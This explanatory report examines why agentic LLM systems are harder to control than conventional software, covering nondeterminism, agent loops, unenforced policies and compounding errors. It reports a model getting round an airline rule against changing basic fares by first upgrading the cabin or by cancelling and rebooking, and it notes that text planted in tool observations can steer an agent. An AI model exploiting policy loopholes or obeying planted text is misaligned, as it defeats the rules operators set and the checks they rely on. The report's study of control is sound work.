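# Why Agentic LLM Systems Are Harder to Control than Deterministic Software

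## What an agentic LLM system is and what controlling software means

An agentic LLM system is software in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in several steps, uses other programs as tools, and determines each next step through its output. Companies use such systems to write code, answer customers and process documents. In a conventional program, a programmer writes out the steps beforehand. Many researchers and security agencies hold that this difference makes agentic systems harder to control. Whether they are right, and why, depends on what "agent" and "control" mean.

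### The parts of an agent

An agentic LLM system is built around a language model, a trained network that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) defines the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it: p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎). To generate text, software picks a token using the next-token probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model by itself only produces text, so it can't open a file or look up a fare.

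A model's context is all the text it can read at a given step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. When a conversation starts, the context contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and the user's request. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The instructions that a developer places at the start of the context are usually called the system prompt.

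A tool call is structured model output that specifies a piece of software to run and its arguments. In one of Bolin's examples, the tool is `shell` and the argument is the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the command and appends the file's text, called the observation, to the context. The harness then sends the whole context back to the model, and the cycle continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because every model has a maximum context length, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter substitute when it grows too long. A run is one execution on one task, from start to finish.

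*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the extra software that supplies tools and memory. Other writers use either word for the whole. This report uses "harness" for both.

The tools themselves are usually conventional programs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. Every database tool in it is a Python function with a deterministic effect, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. The airline agent has thirteen tools, six of which change the database. Most of an agent is therefore ordinary software, and the unusual part is how it arrives at the next tool call and its arguments.

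### Does code or model output choose the next step?

People use the word "agent" loosely, sometimes for anything that contains a language model. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* makes a more useful distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" connect the models and tools, while in an agent, the model directs the process. We can therefore sort designs by whether program code or model output chooses the next step.

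In the simplest design for handling a customer's email to an airline, a program sends the email to a model, gets back a two-line summary and displays it on a clerk's screen. This is a single model call. The summary may be wrong, but the program does the same thing with it every time.

In a workflow, the program might ask a model to label the email as a booking, a change or a refund, and then branch on the label. On the "change" branch, a second model call extracts the reservation number and the new date, then ordinary code checks the fare and updates the booking. The model's label selects the branch, but a programmer wrote every branch, and anyone with the source code can list every possible order of the steps.

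An agent gets the email, a system prompt and a set of tools for tasks such as searching flights and reading, changing or cancelling reservations. Each model output specifies the next tool, and nobody has written down the order or number of steps in advance. With the thirteen tools of Yao and colleagues' airline agent, a run of ten tool calls could follow any of 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, sequences, not counting differences in the arguments passed to each tool. Most of those sequences are absurd and a competent model will practically never produce them, but they aren't excluded as they are in the workflow, where a sequence can't run unless a programmer wrote it.

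The boundary between workflows and agents is somewhat blurred. In one design that Anthropic counts as a workflow, a model decides how to split a task into subtasks and hands them to other model calls. An agent's harness can also leave some decisions to code, such as ending the run after a maximum number of iterations. Anthropic advises starting with the simplest design that does the job. It says a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications, workflows give "predictability and consistency" on well-defined tasks, and agents suit problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. A developer who chooses an agent can no longer list the possible paths in advance, but gets a system that can handle requests nobody anticipated.

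### Control over conventional software

Controlling software means being able to set in advance what it may do, check that it will comply, and stop or correct it. An operator may have one of these abilities without another, such as a working off switch for a system whose behaviour nobody could check beforehand.

Owners of conventional software can set its behaviour in advance in several ways. The written control flow specifies which operation follows which, and under what condition. Types restrict the values that a piece of code accepts, so a compiler can reject a program that passes a passenger's name where a function needs a date. Permissions are enforced outside the program, so a database blocks deletions from an account without the right to delete, whatever code the program runs.

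Engineers check a program by running tests, which compare its output on chosen inputs with the output they expect. A passed test stays informative as long as the same input, under the same conditions, takes the same path again. A mathematical proof goes further and covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. Dignum and Dignum (2025) explain in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that engineers build large systems from modules whose function, inputs and outputs they can guarantee, and that these guarantees later let them show that the complete system does its job.

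When something goes wrong, an operator can kill the process, and a database can undo a half-finished transaction. If the log holds the inputs and the relevant starting conditions, an engineer can replay the failure, find and fix the faulty line, and replay the log again to confirm the repair.

This picture is somewhat too favorable to conventional software, and a fair comparison would be between agents and software as engineers actually build it. Most commercial programs ship without any proof of correctness, tests cover a small fraction of possible inputs, and a program with many simultaneous processes can fail in ways that a replay does not reproduce. Control also does not guarantee correctness. A booking program with a mistake in its fare rule will apply it to every customer until someone notices.

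Government security agencies recommend the same abilities for agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends evaluation throughout development, live interruption, reversible actions, rollback to a known-good version and explicit control flows that limit the agent's planning. It also warns that an agent's logs can be so long, repetitive and loosely structured that it is hard to extract useful signals from them. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

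### One fare rule, written twice

Suppose an airline forbids changes to its cheapest fare, Basic, more than 24 hours after purchase. In a conventional booking program, the function that changes flights might begin like this:

```
if booking.fare == "BASIC" and now - booking.purchased_at > 24 hours:
    refuse the change
```

In a booking agent, the system prompt instead contains the sentence "Customers may not change a Basic fare more than 24 hours after purchase." The agent also has a tool that changes flights, and in this version the tool does not check whether a change is allowed.

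The conditional allows a request at exactly 24 hours, because the comparison is "more than", and it counts from whatever moment the program stores as the time of purchase. The airline may have meant something else, but anyone can find the answer in the code. The cases the conditional doesn't cover arise outside the function. A customer who upgrades from Basic to a more expensive fare and then asks for new flights passes the check, because the fare field no longer reads "BASIC", and one who cancels and books again never reaches the check.

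The sentence also leaves open those two routes and the boundary that the code settled. It doesn't specify whether the clock starts at payment or at confirmation, or whether correcting a passenger's name counts as a change. No code checks the tool call against the sentence, so whether the rule holds in a given run depends on the model's output.

Policies in real tests have the same gaps. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to Yao and colleagues' test, forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin changes on every reservation. It also notes that "the API does not check these for the agent" (the API is the interface through which tools reach the database). A related test, *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), gives the agent its airline policy as the system prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that when the model was asked in *τ²-Bench* to change a basic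 economy booking, it proposed upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. The benchmark expected a refusal and scored the run as a failure, but Anthropic considered the solution legitimate. The company's technical report on the model, as excerpted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes cancelling and rebooking as another route the model found. It adds that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated an intent to prevent any path to modification. This suggests that better wording can close a gap once someone has noticed it.

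Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, went through the *τ²-Bench* airline policy clause by clause and found fifteen such gaps, including whether "within the last 24 hrs" covers a request at exactly 24 hours and when the period begins. Cao then examined runs of three models, each tested four times on each of 50 airline tasks. Seven tasks depended on a gap in the policy, and repeated trials of the same model disagreed more often on those tasks (an average variance of 0.110, against 0.068 on the rest). Seven tasks is a small sample, and Cao concedes that judging which readings are reasonable is somewhat subjective. But a later revision of the benchmark provides good supporting evidence, because its maintainers permitted a workaround in one task and refused it in another, though both tasks involve the same upgrade clause.

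In the shop half of the benchmark, by contrast, Cao found two gaps in the policy, but neither affected any results because the tools had closed them. Once a tool modifies an order, the order loses its "pending" status and the tools reject further changes. Cao's explanation is that simple rules are easier to build into tools than complicated ones. But the audit compares only two domains, so it can't separate the effect of complicated rules from the effect of weak enforcement.

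An airline can also move its written rule into code. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a condition that guards the flight-update tool. Such a check is a gate, meaning program code outside the model that inspects a proposed tool call and allows or blocks it. For the tool it guards, a gate enforces the agent's rule in the same way as the booking program's conditional, though someone at the airline still has to decide whether the rule covers upgrades.

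### The claim in separate premises

Dignum and Dignum argue that traditional software agents, whose designers put in all the knowledge by hand, are controllable but limited, while agents built on language models can produce a decision in any situation but "might sometimes do very unexpected and harmful things". For example, when asked to book flights to a conference, the system might book a return after the last session one time and on the last morning another time, because that flight is on sale.

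A perfectly repeatable system could do the same, because the sale price is a new input and the traveller may never have mentioned wanting to stay to the end. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise attributes different actions after prompts that look identical not only to random variation in the model but also to differences in the context and changes in the environment, neither of which has to do with probability.

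The claim that agents are harder to control than deterministic software therefore needs splitting into at least four premises:

1. Outputs are probabilistic. Software draws each token from a distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions.
2. The model directs the steps. Nobody writes the sequence of actions down beforehand, so nobody can inspect it beforehand.
3. Tools make errors consequential. A mistaken answer misinforms a customer, while a mistaken tool call cancels the customer's flight.
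4. Instructions do not bind. A rule in the system prompt makes some outputs less likely without making any of them impossible.

Each premise needs its own test because each can hold where another fails, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. For example, the email workflow has probabilistic outputs but a fixed set of paths. If an engineer removed all randomness from the booking agent, the fare rule would still be a sentence that no code enforces. A gate on the flight-change tool would enforce the rule there, but the model's outputs would vary as much as before.

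## Determinism, reproducibility and predictability

The premise about probabilistic outputs is the most familiar of the four. It is also the easiest to test, because engineers can switch off the randomness and see which difficulties remain. They first need to know where the randomness enters.

### From scores to a tool call

A language model computes a score for every possible next token. Software then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

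pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the developer chooses. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores before the exponential is applied, and a high one narrows them.

Suppose a customer with a Basic fare asks the booking agent for a later flight, and the agent has three possible tool calls. Looking up the booking has a score of 3, changing the flight has 1, and cancelling the booking has 0. (A tool call consists of many tokens, so these are the scores at the first token where the three calls differ.) At temperature 1, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by that sum gives the first row below. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 6, 2 and 0, and the exponentials become 403.43, 7.39 and 1.

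| Temperature | Look up booking | Change flight | Cancel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Limit as T approaches 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If 10,000 customers sent this email, the agent would cancel about 420 bookings at temperature 1 and about 24 at temperature 0.5. The last row follows because changing the flight is exp(−2/T) times as likely as looking up the booking, and this factor approaches zero as T does. At T = 0.1 it is about two in a billion.

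The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. Software therefore handles that setting separately and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that greedy decoding differs slightly from the formula's limit as T approaches 0. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the limit gives each a probability of one half, while greedy code typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

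At any temperature above zero, software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the range it falls in determines the choice. In the example, the agent looks up the booking if the number is below 0.844, changes the flight if it is from 0.844 to 0.958, and cancels if it is higher. The numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose whole sequence follows from a starting value called the seed. With the same scores, code and seed, the agent makes the same tool call every time. Hydari and Iqbal therefore warn against equating "stochastic" with "unrepeatable".

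### Temperature zero on a shared server

Greedy decoding makes no random draw, so the same request should always produce the same text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

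The explanation begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 at each step, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the first two numbers and the last two separately, it gets 1,000 and 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of additions still affects the last digits, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions.

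The order depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the chip splits it between two processing units and computes (a+b)+(c+d). If there are four rows, each unit already has enough work, so it takes whole rows and computes a+b+c+d. In the example above, a customer who writes at a quiet moment gets 1,010 and one who writes at a busy moment gets 1,000. A difference this small rarely matters, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one is chosen, and all later text then follows from a different token.

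Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel hardware is mostly not the reason a language model's answers vary. Many people had blamed it, on the theory that the order of addition depends on which processing unit finishes first. The lab says that a typical model computation contains no step whose result depends on which unit finishes first, and when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), every result was bit-for-bit identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this, reporting identical results whenever the chip model, the software, the number format and the division of work across chips stayed fixed. A server that received the same set of requests would therefore give the same answers, but an individual user can't arrange that because the set includes everybody else's requests.

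Caching can change an agent's output even on a private server. The harness re-sends the whole context at every step, so servers usually keep a cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed. Reusing the cache also changes the order of addition. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, with temperature zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time. Repeated runs without cache reuse matched in every token in all ten configurations tested. When the cache was reused, the output of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, differed from the recomputed output in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights (its learned numbers) were compressed to four bits each. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but overall accuracy did not detectably change.

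### What identical answers cost

The remedy is to make the computation batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result does not depend on which other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up many numbers so that they add in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some optimisation.

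Developers of serving software soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode was on average 34.35% slower on the two faster versions, compared with the 61.5% slowdown implied by Thinking Machines Lab's 42 seconds. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

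Later measurements found both larger and smaller slowdowns. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed determinism slowed the entire batch and cut the server's total output by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant methods, and built an alternative that fills every batch of requests up to a fixed size while the model generates text. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with up to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into existing software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a production model, also claims "minimal performance overhead" for batch-invariant computation. These groups measured their own systems on different hardware and workloads, so the figures don't form a single trend. But they suggest that the slowdown is an engineering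 problem and that nothing about language models rules out determinism.

The existing deterministic modes are also less complete than their names suggest. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared token scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server split up a prompt, and the use of the cache. Most of the deterministic configurations matched everywhere with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations tested in SGLang and its competitor vLLM produced mismatches under every kind of variation. This is a strict test, since most differences in the last bit never change a token, and Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Xin and colleagues may offer a better indication for ordinary use. They found that changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed its answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

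### Four properties that people run together

When someone complains that an agent is "non-deterministic", they may mean any of several things. It helps to separate four properties:

- A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever all inputs and starting conditions are the same.
- It is reproducible if someone can in practice re-create those inputs and conditions, and so get the same output again.
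- It is predictable if someone can tell, before a run, what it will do.
- It is verifiable if someone can show, before using it, that it obeys a stated rule on every input the rule covers.

(The literature on "verifiable inference" uses the word differently. There it means that an outsider can re-run a request and confirm that a particular model produced the output, which is a use of reproducibility.)

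A conventional program with a timing bug can be deterministic without being reproducible. Suppose two processes in the booking program each check the number of free seats, each find one left, and each sell it. Whether this happens depends on the exact order in which they read and write. If we count that order as an input, the program is deterministic, because the same order oversells the flight every time. But nobody recorded the order, so an engineer who replays the day's requests may see only one sale. Engineers would normally call this program nondeterministic, since they don't think of timing as an input. The label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A shared model server is likewise deterministic for an operator who can see every request, but nondeterministic for each customer, who sees only their own.

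A seeded random program can be reproducible without being predictable. The airline might, for example, draw lots to decide which passengers on an overbooked flight must take a later one. The program takes its seed from the clock when check-in closes and writes it to a log. An auditor can repeat the draw the next day and get the same names, but nobody could have named those passengers the day before the draw. The program is still verifiable. If the code removes children travelling alone from the list before the draw, an engineer can prove that it will never select one, whatever the seed. A system can therefore have a later one of the four properties without having every earlier one.

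The booking agent's language model could be made fully deterministic with greedy decoding, batch-invariant computation, and fixed weights, software and hardware. If the airline then ran the agent on 500 customer emails against the same copy of the database, staff could predict exactly what it would do with any of those emails under the same conditions, because they would have already seen it. For an email that nobody has tried, the only exact way to predict the agent's behavior would be to run the model. No number of such runs could establish that the agent will respect the fare rule on every email a customer might write.

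The strictest definition of determinism here comes from Qin and colleagues, who call a serving system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt, initial sampling state and configuration always produce identical scores and tokens at every position that both reach. They built a system with a machine-checked proof that it meets this definition, even though the server may still schedule and batch requests differently each time. The definition does not cover correctness, as they state, so a system that gave the same wrong answer every time would satisfy it.

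### Is randomness the essential difference?

Many writers on agents believe that nondeterminism makes them hard to control. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Craft to Constitution*, call the language model a "Probabilistic CPU" and blame the unreliability of agents on developers who treat the model like a deterministic CPU. Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández (2026), in *The Three-Ring Architecture*, go further with an argument they call the dice problem.

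They begin by observing that a company is a complicated system in which a small local change can have large effects elsewhere. If a rule-based program causes the trouble, an investigator who knows the state of the system and what the program did can in principle reconstruct the chain of events. They compare such a program to the butterfly of chaos theory, and an agent built on a language model to a die. The agent's hallucinations (outputs that sound plausible but are wrong) are samples from a probability distribution, so on their account an investigator has no cause to find. They conclude that no prompt or output filter can solve the problem and that a deterministic layer must govern such agents. Both work for SciTheWorld, a company that sells such a layer, though this does not make the argument wrong.

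A sampled output can still be traced if the context and seed were logged. Suppose the booking agent cancels a customer's flight and the airline has logged both. An investigator can replay the step, find scores of 3, 1 and 0 and a draw of 0.97, and see that a draw above 0.958 selects the cancellation. SGLang accepts a seed with each request and, according to LMSYS, gives the same output for the same input and seed even at temperatures above zero. Xin and colleagues replayed seeded outputs from a 70-billion-parameter model bit for bit, even when batching and cache use differed.

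Replay has practical limits. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to different hardware, software versions, number formats or divisions of the model across chips. A company that rents a model through a commercial service usually controls none of these, and Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may describe their seed settings as best-effort only. Replaying a whole run also requires a record of what every tool returned. So the dice argument describes many companies' situation today fairly well, even if it is wrong about what is possible.

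An investigator may also not need exact replay. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose recording the starting state, the path the run took, the decision to accept its result and the state that followed. An investigator can then trace how a booking came to be cancelled without rerunning the model. They also argue that comparisons between runs should start with the properties that later steps use, rather than with whether the text is identical, and they call two results equivalent if they agree on those properties. Two differently worded refusals are equivalent for the airline because both leave the booking unchanged, but two polite replies are not equivalent if only one came with a cancellation. The paper offers a design and no experiment, but its definition separates harmless variation from variation that affects later steps.

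A replay can't explain why cancelling had a score of 0. With a score of −5, its probability would have been about 0.03% instead of 4.2%. The score created the risk, and this customer was unlucky in the draw. An investigator faces the same question about the scores of a greedy model, even though it doesn't choose at random.

Much conventional software is nondeterministic too, so nondeterminism can't be what separates agents from it. Timing bugs are one example. Thinking Machines Lab describes another, in which many processing units add to one total in whatever order they finish, so a program can give different results on identical data. Simulations use random numbers on purpose. Nondeterminism can still cause problems in conventional software, and engineers find timing bugs notoriously hard to deal with.

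Even without randomness, an agent is still sensitive to the wording of its input. A deterministic model may look up the booking when a customer writes "please move my flight" and change the flight when another writes "kindly move my flight". Greedy decoding does not ensure that similar requests lead to similar actions. In the Feynman test, rounding differences alone changed the answer, and a different word is a much larger disturbance. Conventional code can also treat similar inputs very differently, as the booking program does at its 24-hour limit. But anyone who reads that function can see that the customer's wording has no effect, because it is not one of the function's inputs.

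Determinism can make a failure more widespread. If changing the flight had the highest score for some email about a Basic fare, an agent at temperature zero would break the airline's rule for everyone who sent that email, while at temperature 1 it would do so for only some of them. But a consistent error is easier to catch. One trial of that email would reveal it, whereas ten trials at temperature 1 would miss the 4.2% cancellation in the earlier example about 65% of the time. Removing randomness therefore makes agents easier to check, but randomness doesn't account for most of the difficulty of controlling them.

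### Is the missing specification the deeper difference?

A better candidate is the lack of a readable specification from which someone could derive what the model will do. Xu and colleagues also mention this when they describe the model's behaviour as learned from data "rather than being explicitly programmed". The booking program's conditional is such a specification, and it covers even bookings that nobody has made yet. The sentence in the agent's system prompt is also readable, but its effect depends on the model's weights, and engineers can't identify which weights contain the fare rule.

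The weights can be seen as an exact specification, because together with the program that runs them, they determine the score of every token in every context. Hydari and Iqbal write out the final step, which multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to get one score per token, and anyone could check that arithmetic by hand. But we can only work out the scores for one context at a time. To learn whether the agent ever changes a Basic fare after 24 hours, we would need a statement about all contexts, and the arithmetic doesn't provide one in a form that people can use.

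The proof by Qin and colleagues illustrates where the boundary lies. It covers every possible request because people wrote the serving software in a programming language, with rules that a proof checker can follow. In the part of the proof on scheduling and caching, they represent each of the model's operations by a symbol and assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. They never needed to know what the model had learned, so the same proof would apparently cover a model trained to cancel every booking.

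Large conventional programs are also hard to understand as a whole, so their difference from language models is one of degree. No single person understands all the code behind an airline's reservations, and parts of it may be older than the staff who maintain it. But engineers can usually find the function that changes flights, read it without reading the rest, and limit what the surrounding code can pass to it. They have no comparable way to isolate the part of a language model that deals with Basic fares.

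The two explanations lead to different conclusions about which of the examples above is harder to control. The greedy booking agent is harder, even though it involves no chance and the overbooking lottery is random. An engineer can prove that the lottery will never select a child travelling alone, but nobody can prove from the agent's weights that it will keep to the fare rule. If randomness were the main obstacle to control, the lottery would be the harder one.

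## The reason-act-observe loop

The second premise is that the model directs the steps. It does this by calling tools in a short loop.

### From ReAct to current agents

Before 2022, researchers mostly had language models either reason in text without looking anything up, or output actions without written reasoning. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined the two. Their model wrote a line of reasoning, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, then read the result and wrote the next line. To their knowledge, this was the first demonstration of a language model reasoning and acting in a closed loop with its environment, although an earlier robotics system had fed observations back to a model.

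In their notation, the context at step t is the whole history of observations (o) and actions (a):

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action given that context. After each step, the action and the resulting observation join the history:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

ReAct expanded the set of actions to include any piece of text, which the paper calls a thought. A thought does not affect the environment, only what the model reads next. It produces no observation, so the new context is (cₜ, aₜ).

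As a program, the loop looks like this:

```
context = system prompt + tool definitions + customer's email
repeat until the step limit:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains a tool call:
        observation = run the tool call
        add observation to context
    else:
        send output to the customer and stop
```

The original experiments used Google's PaLM-540B with no extra training and one to six worked examples in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without written reasoning. On a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, the success rates were 40.0% with written reasoning and 30.1% without it. On one set of encyclopedia questions, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without tools (27.4% against 29.4%), often because the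 model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

Current agents still use the loop but rely much less on worked examples. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check. A single output now usually contains both the reasoning and the tool call, as Franceschelli and Musolesi describe.

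### The booking agent in four steps

Suppose a customer writes, "I can't make my Friday flight to Lisbon. Can you move me to Saturday?" and gives the booking reference K7Q2. A run might go as follows.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fare decides whether a change is allowed. | Look up K7Q2 | Basic fare, bought 20 hours ago, Friday 09:10 |
| 2 | The purchase is less than 24 hours old, so a change is allowed. | Search Saturday flights to Lisbon | One flight at 11:40, seats available |
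| 3 | This flight fits the request. | Change K7Q2 to Saturday 11:40 | Change confirmed |
| 4 | The customer needs the new time. | Write to the customer | None, because the run ends |

Now suppose the search in step 2 returns "no seats". This changes the end of the context, so the model computes different scores for step 3. The agent might search Sunday's flights, try another airport or ask the customer what to do. It might also cancel the booking, since the customer wrote that Friday was impossible. Each action returns its own observation, from which the run can branch again. Anyone who can put text into an observation can use it to influence what the agent does next.

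We can write the probability of a whole path as a product over its steps:

P(path) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | cₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ)

The first factor comes from the model and the second from the environment. With greedy decoding, the first factor is always 1 or 0, but the second can still fall between 0 and 1, because whether Saturday's flight has a free seat depends on what other customers have done. A deterministic agent can therefore take different paths for two customers who send the same email a minute apart.

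### State machines and thermostats

A conventional booking program also has to deal with a full flight, but somebody wrote the branch it follows, whereas nobody wrote the agent's. Engineers often describe such a program as a finite state machine, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. If the program has five states (awaiting a reference, showing the booking, choosing a flight, confirming, finished) and four kinds of input, the table has 20 entries. One entry covers "no seats" while choosing a flight, and an engineer can check all 20 before anyone uses the program.

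Feedback doesn't explain the difference either, because a thermostat has it too. Suppose one turns the heating on below 19°C, turns it off above 21°C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The heating changes the temperature that the thermostat later measures, so its output affects its future input. Nobody can tell when it will switch the heating on next January, because that depends on the weather, but anyone can say what it will do at any temperature. Its full behaviour fits in a table of six entries, one for each combination of heating state (on or off) and temperature range.

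The agent's state is its context. Because contexts have a maximum length, an agent with greedy decoding is also a finite state machine. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, however, its state table would need a row for each of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ full contexts. A conventional program with a gigabyte of memory has even more possible states, but its code sorts them into a few groups. The fare check, for example, treats all bookings alike except for the fare and the time of purchase, so an engineer can test it with a handful of cases. An engineer can't read a reliable grouping of this kind from the model's weights.

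An agent's possible paths aren't written down anywhere before the run, because they include observations that don't exist until the tools have run, and the model's response to each observation is only implicit in the weights. Some limits are fixed in advance, such as the list of tools, the format of their arguments and the maximum number of steps. These rule out some paths, for example any that use a tool the agent doesn't have, but they don't show which of the remaining paths the agent will take.

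Banks have run into this problem with their record-keeping. A bank normally keeps an inventory of its statistical models, such as those that score loan applicants, and records each model's inputs, outputs and validation status. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) argues that for an agent these entries depend on what happens during a run. Validation certifies only the paths the agent happened to take during testing. An outside provider can also update the underlying model on its own schedule, so the validated agent may change without the bank noticing.

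### Do small errors compound?

Even a small error rate at each step may make an agent likely to fail a long task. The usual illustration assumes that a task needs N steps and that each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, so the whole task succeeds with probability pᴺ. If p is 99%, the agent completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete the 50-step task 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

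*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this formula only as a baseline because it leaves out recovery from errors and dependence between them. If the booking agent searches Sunday's flights by mistake, sees the wrong date in the results and searches again, the error adds only one step.

To show how much recovery matters, they describe a run that is always in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never repairs an error, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60% have not failed. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured, but they show that an agent that can repair its errors may fail far less often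 even if it makes errors just as often.

Dependence between errors can also raise the success rate. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 68% of 50-step tasks and 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 61% and 37% if errors were independent. The rates are higher because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks, so more of them occur in tasks that would have failed anyway.

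But dependence can also hurt the agent's performance, because an uncorrected error stays in the context. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers gave models the necessary knowledge and a plan, then planted wrong outputs in the history, and the models' later accuracy fell. In another study they cite, a coding agent built on GPT-4 eventually got 90.5% of its file edits to work, but only 57.2% after an edit had failed. The second result is weaker evidence, because failed edits are more common in difficult files.

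Recovering from every error in a run seems to matter more than recovering from only some. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Easier tasks may allow both more recovery and more completion. Within the same run, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors that were of the same type as an earlier one, but only 47.5% of those that were of a different type. Repairing an error may therefore help agents repair similar ones later.

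Wang and colleagues' main study suggests why some errors persist. They had a language model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. In the larger of their two collections, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, and no response removed the error completely. No human has checked the annotations yet, and the study can't measure how often agents recover because it includes only failed runs.

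Performance does not always decline gradually over a long run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model collapsed into a repetitive loop in some runs and rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear relation to how full the context was.

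### A test with METR's time horizons

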